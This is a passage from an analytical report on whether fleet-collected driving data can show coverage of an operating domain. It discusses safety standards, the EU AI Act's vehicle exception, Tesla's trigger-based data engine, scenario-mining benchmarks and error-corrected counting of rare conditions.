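The framework also includes four established methods of safety analysis. In one, a hazard and operability study, engineers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the dataset. For example, they use "no" to ask what would happen if the data contained no pedestrians at night. In another, they work backwards from an accident to possible causes in the data. These methods help engineers find gaps without watching every clip, but they depend on the engineers' knowledge of what can go wrong.

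Abbaspour and colleagues then examined published datasets and tools for explicit evidence of the nine properties. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset all had explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability. Evidence of completeness and representativeness was only partial, because the publications set no coverage targets and did not compare the data with an intended ODD. These are among the best-documented driving datasets, so a private fleet dataset is unlikely to do better without deliberate work.

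The worked example requires a perception dataset to have at least 10,000 fully labelled images, so it does not test the framework at fleet scale. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 labelled fails the check, which can therefore catch a broken labelling process. But 10,000 labelled photographs of one sunny street would pass. The paper requires reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are enough for the ODD, but gives no calculation for doing so.

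Another requirement excludes images in which more than 70% of a pedestrian is hidden, which may keep the labels reliable. But a car should also be trained for cases such as a child three-quarters hidden behind a parked van, so the developer would need to cover them elsewhere.

The framework is therefore a plausible plan for compliance but does not yet demonstrate it. Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge that dataset development and safety evaluation must keep pace with rapid changes to the models, and call for scalable, automated ways to do this.

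### The EU AI Act and its exception for vehicles

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the clearest legal version of a coverage requirement. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. To the extent this purpose requires, the data must also take into account the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Companies must consider where the data came from and identify any relevant gaps.

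If Article 10 applied to cars, a system trained mostly in California and sold in Norway would need data that reflect Norwegian roads, signs, weather and driving habits, however much other video it was trained on. The company could combine local recordings with its existing fleet data to meet this requirement. It would find it much harder to show that a web-scale pretraining set is relevant and as complete as possible for driving in Norway.

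Carmakers do not have to meet the requirements in Article 10 of the EU AI Act directly. Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's provisions to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, Section B, and Article 10 is not among them. Section B includes Regulation 2018/858, on the approval of motor vehicles, and Regulation 2019/2144, on their general safety. Lawmakers chose to work through the existing type-approval system, in which a national authority checks a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it across the EU.

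The Act instead amends the two vehicle regulations through Articles 107 and 109. When the European Commission adopts certain detailed rules under them for AI safety components, it must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account, including Article 10. These requirements therefore reach carmakers only through the rules the Commission writes. Because the Commission only has to take them into account, it can adapt Article 10 rather than repeat it word for word.

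The Act's changing timetable matters less for cars than for other products, because the Act places no direct Article 10 duty on manufacturers of type-approved vehicles. The 2024 text set August 2027 as the start date for the requirements on high-risk AI in regulated products, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. The Act's separate duties for providers of general-purpose models could still matter to a company that builds a driving system on such a model.

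### Where fleet evidence falls short

The table lists the main requirements in the four documents. It assumes a competent fleet developer who keeps each clip's time and location and can search the video.

| Requirement | Evidence from a designed dataset | Evidence from a fleet dataset | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the place and conditions of use (Article 10) | A collection plan based on the ODD | Location, time and weather for each clip | The fleet may hardly have driven in a new market |
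| Completeness (ISO/PAS 8800, Article 10) | Counts for each listed condition | Checked search results for named conditions | Nobody searches for a condition that is missing from the list |
| Representativeness (ISO/PAS 8800, Article 10) | Comparison with expected traffic | A very large sample of real traffic | Customers' routes and the rules for uploading clips distort the sample |
| Traceability (ISO/PAS 8800) | Links from each safety requirement to planned recordings | Links that engineers add after collection | Pretraining data may have no usable records |
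| Independence of test data (ISO/PAS 8800) | Separate routes or collection teams | Separation by location and vehicle | The developer may not know whether pretraining data include the test scenes |
| Search for unknown hazards (ISO 21448) | Expert analysis and targeted tests | Rare events from millions of hours of driving | Someone must recognise that an event is hazardous for this network |
| Argument for each ODD exclusion (UL 4600) | A list that shows which conditions are missing | Failures and surprises in operation | The developer may discover a gap only after an incident |

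Fleet data is better than designed data for finding unknown hazards, and it can be more representative if the developer corrects for how clips reach the dataset. More video from the same fleet would not close the most serious gaps, which concern conditions that nobody has listed and data that the developer did not collect.

### Whether process and results can replace coverage

On a strict reading, fleet-trained systems don't meet these requirements because the developer cannot trace each dataset requirement to the recordings that satisfy it, a problem that is clearest with pretrained models.

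A more permissive reading relies on process and results. UL 4600 requires an argument that risk is acceptable, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires a controlled way to find and correct insufficiencies, but neither requires a perfect inventory. Work by Ullrich and colleagues supports this reading. They don't expect formal proofs of safety for such complex systems at this stage, and propose that developers repeatedly explore, observe and correct. If observations contradict an assumption in the training data, the developer can improve the system or narrow its use until the assumption holds.

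Koopman (2021) also combines engineering rigour, practicable validation and a strong safety culture with feedback from the field. But he warns that a developer can reach only the first few "nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) by brute force.

To demonstrate a rate below one fatal crash per 100 million miles at the 95% confidence level, a developer would need about 300 million miles with no fatal crashes. If heavy rain accounts for 1% of driving, demonstrating the same rate in heavy rain would take about 30 billion miles in total. If the developer retrains the network along the way, it must also explain why the earlier miles still count. Good overall results therefore cannot replace evidence about each condition, at least for rare conditions and severe accidents.

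Safety researchers who accept the need for new kinds of evidence are also cautious about how much it can establish. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse why uncertainty arises in safety arguments for autonomous systems in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They identify extensions to conventional methods which, in combination, "may go some way to reducing these gaps". Some uncertainty about the argument itself would remain, and a developer would have to acknowledge it and decide whether the vehicle is still safe enough to use.

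The permissive reading fits the wording of UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 better, but it is only convincing if the developer tests the finished system condition by condition. Hawkins likewise requires test cases that adequately verify the safety requirements across the system's specified range of inputs, each with a pass/fail criterion. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team build the test set and include difficult combinations, such as fog, low light and partly hidden signs. A fleet developer can build such a test set too, but for an end-to-end system the developer would have to evaluate the driving itself, preferably in closed loop.

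## Tesla's fleet data engine

Tesla's engineers start from a mistake the car made, not from a list of operating conditions. They collect similar moments from customers' cars and retrain the network on them, in a loop that engineers call a data engine. Many rounds of this produce a very large dataset that nobody designed as a whole, although people chose what to add in each round.

Other developers work in much the same way. Abbaspour and colleagues name Momenta, Aurora and Rivian as examples, and describe a critic model at Waymo that flags poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles. Tesla has explained its own loop in unusual detail, in conference talks and in a European patent, Andrej Karpathy's *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (2025). Karpathy led Tesla's AI work when the company applied for the patent in 2019. A patent lists options, and Tesla may not use all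 of them.

### From a failure to a new release

The patent's main example is a network that has difficulty with tunnel exits. Engineers first gather images with and without tunnel exits, perhaps a few hundred. They run these through a copy of the network that is already in the cars, take the output of one of its middle layers, and train a small classifier to recognise tunnel exits from that output. This classifier is the trigger. In its simplest form it calculates a score for each moment x:

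score(x) = w · h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the middle layer's output (for instance, 1,024 numbers), w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. A score near 1 means the camera probably shows a tunnel exit, and a score near −1 means it probably does not. The car already calculates h(x), so the trigger needs little extra computing power, and Tesla can send it over the air without changing the driving software. According to Karpathy, a trigger for cobblestone roads could begin collecting images within minutes.

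The car uploads data from a moment if the score passes a threshold, such as 0.5, and any further conditions hold. Engineers can restrict a trigger to dawn and dusk, to one upload every 30 minutes, or to moments just after the driver has switched off the automation. A car might store 100 triggers but run only 20 to 40 at once, and switch one on when the map shows a tunnel nearby. If enough cars upload from the same place, Tesla's server can request uploads from other cars there even when their scores are low, which helps when the trigger fails from certain angles.

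Reviewers, or a more accurate model, then discard the clips that don't show a tunnel exit. CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021) describes clips of 45 seconds to a minute, with video, GPS and motion data, from customers' cars and Tesla's engineering cars. The company also records with cars that carry lidar and radar, according to Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice*. Tesla labels the remaining clips in the data centre, using networks too large to run in a car. These networks can also use later frames to work out what happened earlier. If a truck hides a cyclist for two seconds, they can fill in the cyclist's path once the cyclist reappears. People check and correct the labels.

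Tesla retrains the network on the enlarged dataset and installs it in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it runs without controlling anything. Engineers compare its output with that of the old network and with what the driver did. Errors become new tests and training examples. Once the network is good enough, Tesla releases it. The old triggers then stop working because the new network's middle layer produces different numbers, so engineers have to train new triggers.

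### Seven rounds in 2021

Karpathy gave figures for one such dataset at a workshop in June 2021, shortly after Tesla began shipping cars without radar. Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* reports that the team wrote 221 triggers by hand. This took four months, and the network went through seven rounds of silent testing, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). The final dataset contained one million ten-second clips with six billion labelled objects, and took up 1.5 petabytes. NVIDIA, which supplied the training chips, gives the same clip count and size.

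The one million ten-second clips in the 2021 dataset total about 2,800 hours. In October 2025, in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy put the fleet's driving at 500 years per day, or about 4.4 million hours. Storing all of it would take nearly 1,600 times the space of the 2021 dataset every day, so Tesla has to select what it keeps. In a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy explained that the company identifies interesting moments first, because collecting everything and filtering it afterwards would waste resources. A moment that no trigger selects is presumably lost, so nobody can search for it later.

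Some of the 221 triggers flagged inconsistencies, such as conflicting detections of an object from two cameras. Others flagged situations, such as tunnel entrances or cars with things on the roof. When an audience member asked whether software could write the triggers, Karpathy doubted it and called a tunnel trigger "something semantic that you as a person have to intuit". The triggers formed a kind of list of conditions, but it came from failures and engineers' hunches, and there was no ODD to check it against.

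A single entry on such a list can bring in a lot of data. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* reports that Tesla gathered tens of thousands of new stop-sign examples. At a 2022 company event, Tesla described a network that could not tell whether a car at a junction had stopped for good. Engineers added 14,000 similar videos from the fleet or from simulation, according to 42HOW's *Robots, Self-Driving Technology, and Supercomputing Centers* (2022).

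### When the driver's action became the label

In 2021, Tesla's labels were boxes around objects, with each object's distance and speed. Elluswamy's *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* (2023) still had a separate part on automatic labelling of fleet data. By October 2025, Elluswamy described the detection of vehicles and road edges as an auxiliary output of Tesla's end-to-end network. The main training target was now the driver's own steering and braking, which need no separate labelling. In February 2026, Elluswamy also mentioned rewards as a possible target, with penalties for collisions in simulation.

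Tesla still needs labels to train triggers, check the auxiliary outputs and assemble test sets. An engineer could search the 2021 dataset for every clip with a cyclist because people or software had labelled the cyclists. But if the only label is what the driver did, the engineer has to label the cyclists before searching for them.

The new target also has faults. Most drivers roll through stop signs, so a model trained on human driving can learn to do the same. This is an exception to Elluswamy's argument, in a post quoted by Teslarati, that robots trained on human data learn values "aligned with what humans value".

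Silent comparison also became less informative. Radar could show that a network had misjudged a distance, but a network can choose a different action from the driver without being wrong, because several actions may be acceptable. The comparison is also open-loop, and Elluswamy warned that a model trained on a lot of driver data can look excellent in open-loop tests and still drive badly.

Tesla therefore replays old failures in a closed-loop simulator built on a world model. In one, the older software had passed too close to a person walking a dog, and the newer software left more room. A stop sign was missing from the generated scene, which Elluswamy considered unimportant. That seems right for this test, but someone has to make the same judgement about every replay. In his June 2026 talk, also titled *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy said the simulator can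 learn from the same dataset as the driving network. If so, a condition missing from the training data could also be missing from the test.

### How triggers change the mix of data

The effect of all this selection can be written as a formula. Let p_fleet(x) be how common moments like x are in the fleet's driving, and let s(x) be the probability that such a moment ends up in the training set. The mix of moments in the training set is then

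p_train(x) = p_fleet(x) · s(x) / Z

where Z is the share of all driving that Tesla keeps.

Suppose loose cattle appear on the road in 1 of every 100,000 hours. The fleet records 1,000,000 hours, so 10 contain cattle, and a trigger selects half of those. A training set of 10,000 hours then has 5 hours with cattle. A random sample of the same size would have 0.1 hours, or six minutes. In the formula, s is 0.5 for cattle and Z is 0.01, so cattle are 50 times as common in the training set as on the road.

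Suppose another condition is just as rare but has no trigger, such as a traffic light that has fallen onto the road. If triggers for other things supply 8,000 hours of the training set and random sampling supplies 2,000, the set will contain just over a minute of fallen traffic lights. It will contain 250 times as much footage of cattle, only because an engineer had already noticed the problem with cattle.

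The half that a trigger catches may also be unrepresentative. If five of the ten hours with cattle are in daylight and five at night, a trigger that catches 90% of the daylight hours and 10% of the night hours still delivers five hours, but only half an hour of that is at night. This is a realistic worry because the trigger works from the middle layers of the network that needs improvement. If those layers barely respond to a dark cow on an unlit road, the trigger will probably miss it.

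Tesla can also find failures that nobody has named, by comparing what the network predicted with what happened. In an example from Touretzky's (2022) *notes from Tesla's AI Day*, the software, running silently, planned to yield to a car at a junction, but the human driver recognised that the car was parked and empty and drove past. That disagreement produced a useful training example without a trigger for parked cars.

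However, this method misses cases where the driver and the network make the same mistake. A network that imitates drivers will tend to reproduce their bad habits, so rolling through a stop sign would rarely cause an upload.

### Attempts to automate the loop

Academic researchers have tried to automate the work that Karpathy thought a person had to do. *AIDE* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses vision-language and large language models to improve an object detector. It identifies a problem, selects suitable data, labels them automatically, checks the new model on generated scenarios and repeats the cycle. Applied to OWL-v2, a detector that isn't limited to fixed categories, it raised average precision on new kinds of object by 3.5 points to 13.2% without human annotation, which is still far too low for a car to rely on. Software can also notice a missing type of object more easily than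 a difficult situation made up of ordinary objects.

*CorrectAD* (2025) applies a similar loop to end-to-end planners. A software agent analyses the planner's failures and writes requirements for new data. A generative model produces matching video, and the researchers fine-tune the planner on old and new data together. Each clip comes with the requirement that led to it, so an engineer can trace it to a failure. Tesla's uploads could have a similar link through the trigger's identifier. In both cases the link leads to a detected failure, so a condition in the ODD that has not yet caused one has no data linked to it.

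Automatic label checking has limits as well. *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models could find wrong labels in two public driving datasets. Without further training, the models were good at spotting misnamed objects but had clear difficulty spotting misplaced bounding boxes, which matter at least as much when a car has to brake for a pedestrian.

### Unlisted conditions and missing denominators

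The best argument for the data engine is that it finds conditions no planner would have listed. Elluswamy showed a Tesla that waited for chickens to cross and another that reversed and drove around geese because they were standing still. An ODD description might include animals on the road, but it probably wouldn't specify whether they are about to move. In another clip, the car ahead spun out on a highway, hit the barrier and bounced back, and the Tesla had begun to brake before the impact. Rabe's constraints would exclude this kind of scene. No developer could safely stage it in traffic, but a large fleet regularly records similar ones.

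These are clips that Tesla chose to show, so they demonstrate that the system can do such things and not how often it fails. The training data can't supply that figure either, because they have no denominator. To estimate how common a condition is, an engineer needs to calculate

rate = n / (H · q)

where n is the number of hours caught, H is the number of hours during which the trigger ran, and q is the share of real cases it catches. For the cattle, this gives 5 / (1,000,000 × 0.5), or 1 in 100,000. If the trigger really catches only a tenth of cases, the same five hours imply a rate of 1 in 20,000. H is uncertain too if cars switch between triggers, and a limit of one upload every 30 minutes hides repeated encounters.

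Triggers also change over time. If a new version catches 80% of the cattle instead of 50%, uploads rise from five hours to eight although nothing has changed on the road. Engineers also change what they look for because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a scenario loses training value once the model handles it well. A dataset built up over several years therefore contains clips chosen by many selection functions, and its clip counts don't directly measure how often something occurs on the road.

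The formula also starts from the fleet's driving, which differs from the ODD because customers live in particular places and many stay home in a snowstorm. Triggers can correct the proportions in the data, but they cannot collect situations that no car encounters. Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell, made a related objection in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, saying that some cases are unique and nobody can train for them.

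Tesla's answer is that the network generalises. According to Elluswamy, the first version it shipped in China had "literally zero China data", and he showed videos of it coping with dense fog and narrow mountain roads. In the formula, s was zero for every moment of driving in China. If the system drove well there, a strict requirement for coverage in the training data would have kept it out of a country where it was useful. But videos cannot establish a failure rate, and Tesla cannot have based its decision to release the system in China on that coverage. In the same talk, Elluswamy described driving with the system as twice as safe as manual driving, over more than 10 billion miles. That comparison separates highways from city streets but does not break the results down by country or weather, and drivers choose when to switch the system on.

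The data engine is probably better than a fixed dataset for improving a driving system, because it keeps turning up new problems. But it is much weaker as evidence about an operating domain, since a large number of clips of one condition may mean that the condition is common, that the trigger for collecting them fires easily, or that the system handled it badly in the past.

### Records that would restore traceability

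Tesla could recover much of the missing information without changing how it trains, because the patent already lists many details that a car can send with each clip.

| Record | Does the patent include it? | What an assessor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place, weather and road conditions of each clip | Yes | Count the clips for each ODD condition |
| Trigger, score, network and software version | Yes | Find out why the car uploaded the clip |
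| Hours and places in which each trigger ran, including those with no uploads | No | Calculate a rate |
| Share of real cases that each trigger catches | Only accuracy on a validation set | Estimate how many cases it missed |
| Clips that reviewers discarded, with reasons | No | Check for bias after the upload |
| Contents of the training set for each released network | No | Connect a release to its data |

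The share of cases a trigger catches is the hardest figure to establish. Tesla could upload a small random sample of driving, label it and check what the triggers had missed. This works for rain or roundabouts, but for the cattle, 100,000 hours of random driving would yield only about one hour of examples.

Engineers could estimate the total hours of a rare condition, including those no trigger caught, with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two differently built triggers catch five and four hours of driving with cattle in view, and two of those hours are caught by both. If the triggers work independently, the true total is about 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 hours. Triggers that use the same middle layer of the network would tend to miss the same cases, so the estimate would be too low.

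These records would connect a clip to an operating domain only if Tesla had defined the domain in enough detail. In a deposition about a fatal 2018 crash, Elluswamy did not know the term "operational design domain" (ODD), according to The Autopian's *Tesla's Faked 2016 Autopilot Video*, which relies on an automated-vehicle engineer's reading of the transcript. It would be surprising if the ODD had guided the company's data collection, although someone can think carefully about road conditions without knowing the term.

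Tesla does seem to do something closer to the older practice when it tests. A random sample of fleet data would be mostly dull highway driving, so the team uses the data engine to build what Elluswamy called a "balanced, fully covering eval set", a task he described as very tedious. Judging whether the set is balanced requires deciding which conditions belong in it, so an assessor should ask for the list of conditions and the results for each.

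## Searching unlabelled driving logs to reconstruct coverage

An assessor with a list of conditions can use software to search a developer's recordings for each one, even if nobody labelled the recordings at the time. Engineers call this scenario mining. In principle it could rebuild the link between the ODD and the data after collection has ended, by giving a count for every condition. But the counts are only as accurate as the search, and small search errors can make the counts for rare conditions meaningless.

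### How RefAV turns a sentence into a search

*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduced a large public test of scenario mining. A system receives a driving log and a plain-language description, such as a vehicle turning left through the car's path in the rain. It must determine whether the described event happens in the log, when it starts and ends, and which road users are involved. The logs come from the Argoverse 2 dataset, which has 1,000 recordings of 15 to 20 seconds with video, laser scans, detailed maps and annotated 3D tracks of 30 kinds of object.

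RefProg, the team's own baseline, works in four steps:

1. Perception software processes the log and produces a track for every road user, with its position, size and direction at each moment.
2. A language model receives the description and a list of small search functions. Some check what an object is doing, such as turning or changing lanes. Others check how two objects relate, or combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".
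3. The model writes a short program from these functions. For a pedestrian crossing illegally in front of a car, the program selects the pedestrians, removes those on a crosswalk, and keeps those who cross the car's path.
4. The program runs on the tracks and returns the matching road users and times.

An engineer can read the program and see exactly what counted as a match, which would be useful in a safety case.

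Davidson and colleagues produced most of the correct answers in a similar way, but they ran the programs on the annotated tracks and checked the results on video. They put the automatic step's success rate at 70% and the checking time at 200 hours. One program meant to find a car following a cyclist also matched cars and cyclists travelling in opposite directions. Of the 10,000 descriptions, 2,090 match nothing in the log they are paired with. People defined only 120 of the 10,000 by hand, so the original benchmark mostly tests scenarios that the functions can express.

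### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The main score, HOTA-Temporal, combines how well a system detects the right road users (DetA) with how well it follows each of them over time (AssA). It counts only the moments when the scenario is happening:

HOTA_α = √(DetA_α · AssA_α)

The final figure averages this over 19 values of α, which sets how closely the positions must match. A perfect system would score 100.

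To measure coverage, an assessor needs only to know which logs contain the scenario. Log balanced accuracy is closer to this:

BA = ½ · (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

TP is the number of logs with the scenario that the system found, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of logs without the scenario that the system correctly left out, and FP is the number it wrongly flagged. The first fraction is sensitivity and the second is specificity. A system that flagged every log would score 50%.

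| Year | System | HOTA-Temporal | Log balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2025 | RefProg (baseline) | 50.1 | 71.8% |
| 2025 | Zeekr UMCV (winner) | 53.4 | 66.3% |
| 2026 | RefProg (baseline) | 26.3 | 70.5% |
| 2026 | HYU_OASIS (winner) | 38.5 | 77.1% |
| 2026 | MTL (second place) | 37.0 | 80.8% |
| 2026 | AutoMine (third place) | 36.4 | 76.3% |

The 2026 figures come from the leaderboard in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026). They aren't comparable with the 2025 figures because the organisers changed the test. According to the *RefAV* code page, the organisers increased the number of visual events from 120 to 600 and gave every description both positive and negative examples.

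In 2025, the top three teams all beat the baseline on the main score but did worse than it at identifying which logs contained the scenario. A team can win by locating road users more precisely, which does little to improve a coverage count. Better tracking would not fix every error. When Davidson and colleagues gave RefProg the annotated tracks, log balanced accuracy rose only to 81.1%, so the programs themselves caused many of the remaining errors.

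RefProg also failed on descriptions of weather and lighting, because its functions could not express them. These conditions appear in almost every ODD. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from Xiaomi that uses a vision-language model to check the weather, the road surface, traffic lights and whether something hides a road user. Adding this model and more robust motion functions raised HOTA-Temporal on the validation data from 24.0 to 31.5, the largest gain from any component. AutoMine also won a separate ranking for finding the right moments, with a balanced accuracy of 77.2%.

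Cao and colleagues found that the wording of a description affected the search results. Their system rewrites each description before searching, under rules that forbid replacing "stopped" with "parked" or "passing" with "overtaking". An assessor would need to word descriptions with similar care, since the term "heavy rain" in an ODD does not specify how much rain counts as heavy.

Speed is another obstacle. Davidson and colleagues considered RefProg too slow for real-world use, and Argoverse 2 contains only about 4.2 hours of driving. *SMc2f* (January 2026) applies a coarse filter to the logs, then searches the remaining ones in detail. It reports gains in both speed and accuracy, but the detailed search misses any log that the filter wrongly rejects.

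### SCOUT and the cost of labelling a fleet

*SCOUT*, from researchers at Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, replaces free descriptions with a fixed list of 68 types of conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path. The types come from a large study of human driving in the United States. The data are 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from a fleet of automated vehicles.

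The researchers started with 10,000 labelled scenes and used 8,000 of them to fine-tune a vision-language model. This model labelled the other 80,000 scenes. They then trained a much smaller network, SCOUT, to predict the labels from numbers that the vehicle's perception software had already calculated. On the 2,000 scenes held back from the first set, the large model achieved an average F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT 0.80. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of hits that are real.)

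SCOUT took 7.3 seconds on average, compared with 69.4 seconds for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. If these times are per scene, a million scenes would take one graphics processor about 12 weeks with SCOUT and more than two years with the large model.

The paper treats the first 10,000 labels as human ground truth, although they came from a mostly automated tool designed by experts. The score of 0.80 therefore measures agreement with that tool, and any mistake the tool makes consistently would count as correct. The researchers say the same process would work with fully human labels.

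SCOUT's list covers conflicts between road users, so an assessor could not use it to measure how much fog or darkness the data contain. Like Tesla's triggers, SCOUT relies on the vehicle's own perception features, so it may miss what the vehicle's perception misses. It is a practical way to find which common conflicts a fleet has recorded, but the published scores give little indication of how well it finds very rare ones.

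### Why rare conditions break the count

Suppose a condition appears in 1 of every 10,000 clips, and an automatic tagger has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a million clips, 100 contain the condition and the tagger finds 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. The developer sees 10,089 hits, which is about 1% of all clips and about 100 times the true number, and fewer than 1% of these hits are real.

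A tagger with 99% specificity would be better than most current mining systems. If MTL's errors in the 2026 challenge were evenly divided between false positives and false negatives, it would flag about 19% of the logs that don't contain a scenario.

In *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026) searched 850 Argoverse 2 logs for a school bus that had stopped and extended its stop sign. None of the logs contained one, so the team added seven dashcam videos that did. A vision-language model checked the sign frame by frame. At the level of whole logs, it found all seven real cases and wrongly flagged seven Argoverse 2 logs, for a specificity of 99.2%. A search of Argoverse 2 alone would therefore have returned seven logs, all of them false positives.

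If the error rates are known, a standard formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, corrects the count:

π̂ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here π̂ is the estimated true share of clips with the condition, p is the share the tagger flags, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. In the example, (0.010089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) gives 0.0001, which matches the true share.

The formula works well for common conditions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used it to adjust a reported rate of 26.1% to 26.5%. For a rare condition, a small error in the assumed specificity makes the result badly wrong. The table shows the effect of assuming a specificity of 99% when the true value differs by 0.1 percentage points.

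| True specificity | Share flagged | Corrected estimate | True share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 98.9% | 1.109% | 0.122% | 0.010% |
| 99.0% | 1.009% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| 99.1% | 0.909% | −0.102% | 0.010% |

The estimate is negative when the tagger flags a smaller share of clips than its assumed false-positive rate. Reviewers would have to check about 100 million clips without the condition to measure specificity with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points, which is a tenth of the true share here.

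The formula also assumes that error rates are the same across the whole dataset, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, acknowledges. Driving data often violate this assumption. Suppose the tagger wrongly flags 0.75% of daytime clips and 2% of night clips, and 20% of the validation clips were recorded at night, so its overall false-positive rate is 1%. If the share of night clips doubles in winter, the corrected estimate rises to 29 times the true share, even though the condition is no more common.

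If the tagger finds no examples of a condition, no correction can recover the condition's true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about reweighting the results of automated checks on AI agents. An assessor who sees zero hits can't tell whether the fleet never met the condition or the tagger can't recognise it.

As with the larger fleet search described earlier, the practical answer is to have people check the hits, which here takes about 28 hours and leaves 90 real clips. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, takes a related approach, applying the correction only within a subset where most reports are real cases.

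The remaining uncertainty is how many clips the tagger missed. If engineers tested it on 20 known examples and it found 18, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, so the 90 clips would imply a total of 91 to 132. That range is precise enough for most purposes if the 20 examples are as hard to detect as the clips in the logs. Examples found with a similar tagger are probably too easy.

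### RISC and the search for likely failures

Mining can also help a developer decide which recordings to test. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, starts from safety concerns and turns them into "risk slices", which are subsets of the data such as night scenes or pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles. A language model suggested slices and engineering judgement reduced them to six. Each slice i has a weight:

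w_i ∝ severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Exposure is how plausible the condition is in the ODD. Overreliance is the risk that good average results make people trust the system too much. Each image x then receives a score:

r(x) = Σ w_i · z_i(x) + λ · u(x)

Here z_i(x) is 1 if the image belongs to slice i and 0 otherwise, u(x) is an optional measure of uncertainty or poor image quality, and λ is its weight. For example, an image with small pedestrians (0.15), a crowd (0.08) and a partly hidden pedestrian (0.23) scores 0.46. The developer tests the images with the highest scores.

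Hüger, of the automotive software company CARIAD, tried this on 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, using a small pedestrian detector and the dataset's pedestrian annotations as ground truth. An image counted as a critical failure if it belonged to at least one risk slice and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. Among 200 randomly chosen images, 34.0% were critical failures. Choosing images by simple hand-written rules raised this to 35.0%, and choosing them by risk score raised it to 98.5%.

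Most of this increase follows from the definition. No slice applied to 634 of the 1,000 images, so these could never count as critical failures. A random sample could therefore be expected to reach at most about 37%, and it came close. The detector also missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random sample and 87.3% in the risk-based one, so almost any image with pedestrians would have revealed a failure. Hüger notes that the measure is not an unbiased estimate of performance.

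The method concentrated testing on the chosen conditions, raising the share of images with small pedestrians from 23.5% to 83.0% and the share with partly hidden pedestrians from 15.0% to 61.0%. But the tags came from the detector's own output. A pedestrian that the detector missed entirely produced no tag, so the search may have left out some of the worst failures.

RISC's reporting rule may be more useful than its search. The 1,000 images included only two night scenes and three with glare, and none of the glare images were in the final 200. Under the rule, the developer still publishes the overall result but must state that the evidence for night and glare is weak. An assessor could then restrict the system's use in those conditions or ask for more data.

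### From the logs to the training set to the model

If a search finds 100 real clips of wheelchair users at night, the condition is in the logs, but the developer may have trained on only 40 of those clips because the others failed a quality check or arrived after training began. To show that the condition was in the training set, the developer needs a list of the clips it used to train each released model, and ideally a record of how often it used each one. Searching the fleet's logs also misses data from elsewhere, such as web images used to pretrain a model.

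Even a complete training list doesn't show that the model learned to handle wheelchair users at night. To find out, the developer has to test the model on clips it wasn't trained on, but when clips are scarce, holding some back leaves too few for training. If the developer holds back 50 of the 100 clips and the model handles all 50 correctly, its true failure rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. The tests would also have to be closed-loop.

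Mining is better suited to building test sets than to proving that training data were complete. In a test set, reviewers can discard false hits, and a missed clip usually means only one fewer test case. But a claim of complete coverage depends on the accuracy of every count, including counts of zero.

### Conditions that no search can find

Someone has to think of a condition before searching for it. Davidson and colleagues describe the "Pittsburgh left", a common but technically illegal move in Pittsburgh in which a driver turns left before oncoming traffic moves off. An engineer from elsewhere might never search for it, although a broad query for left turns across the car's path would return it among many ordinary turns. To find unusual behaviour that their functions could not describe, Davidson and colleagues watched every video in the validation and test sets. This takes little more than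 an hour for 300 short logs, but it is impossible for a fleet's logs.

Software can group similar recordings without being given a description, and a language model can suggest conditions that engineers forgot. But people still have to recognise what the recordings in a group have in common, and Hüger expects a language model to suggest mainly obvious risks. Some conditions are also hard to detect, even when they are easy to describe. For example, the model suggested pedestrians at crosswalks, but Hüger had to drop this condition because it could not be identified reliably from the available signals.

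Other conditions are never recorded in a usable form. RefAV includes only objects within 50 metres of the car, a distance covered in less than two seconds at 108 km/h. Ramdhan and colleagues' search for school buses of any kind found only 57% of their appearances in the benchmark, largely because other objects partly hid the buses from the camera. The dataset's annotations revealed those misses. If fog hides a cyclist from every sensor, there is no track or image to search, and the road appears empty in the log. The developer would probably learn of the cyclist only from another source, such as a crash report or another vehicle's recording.

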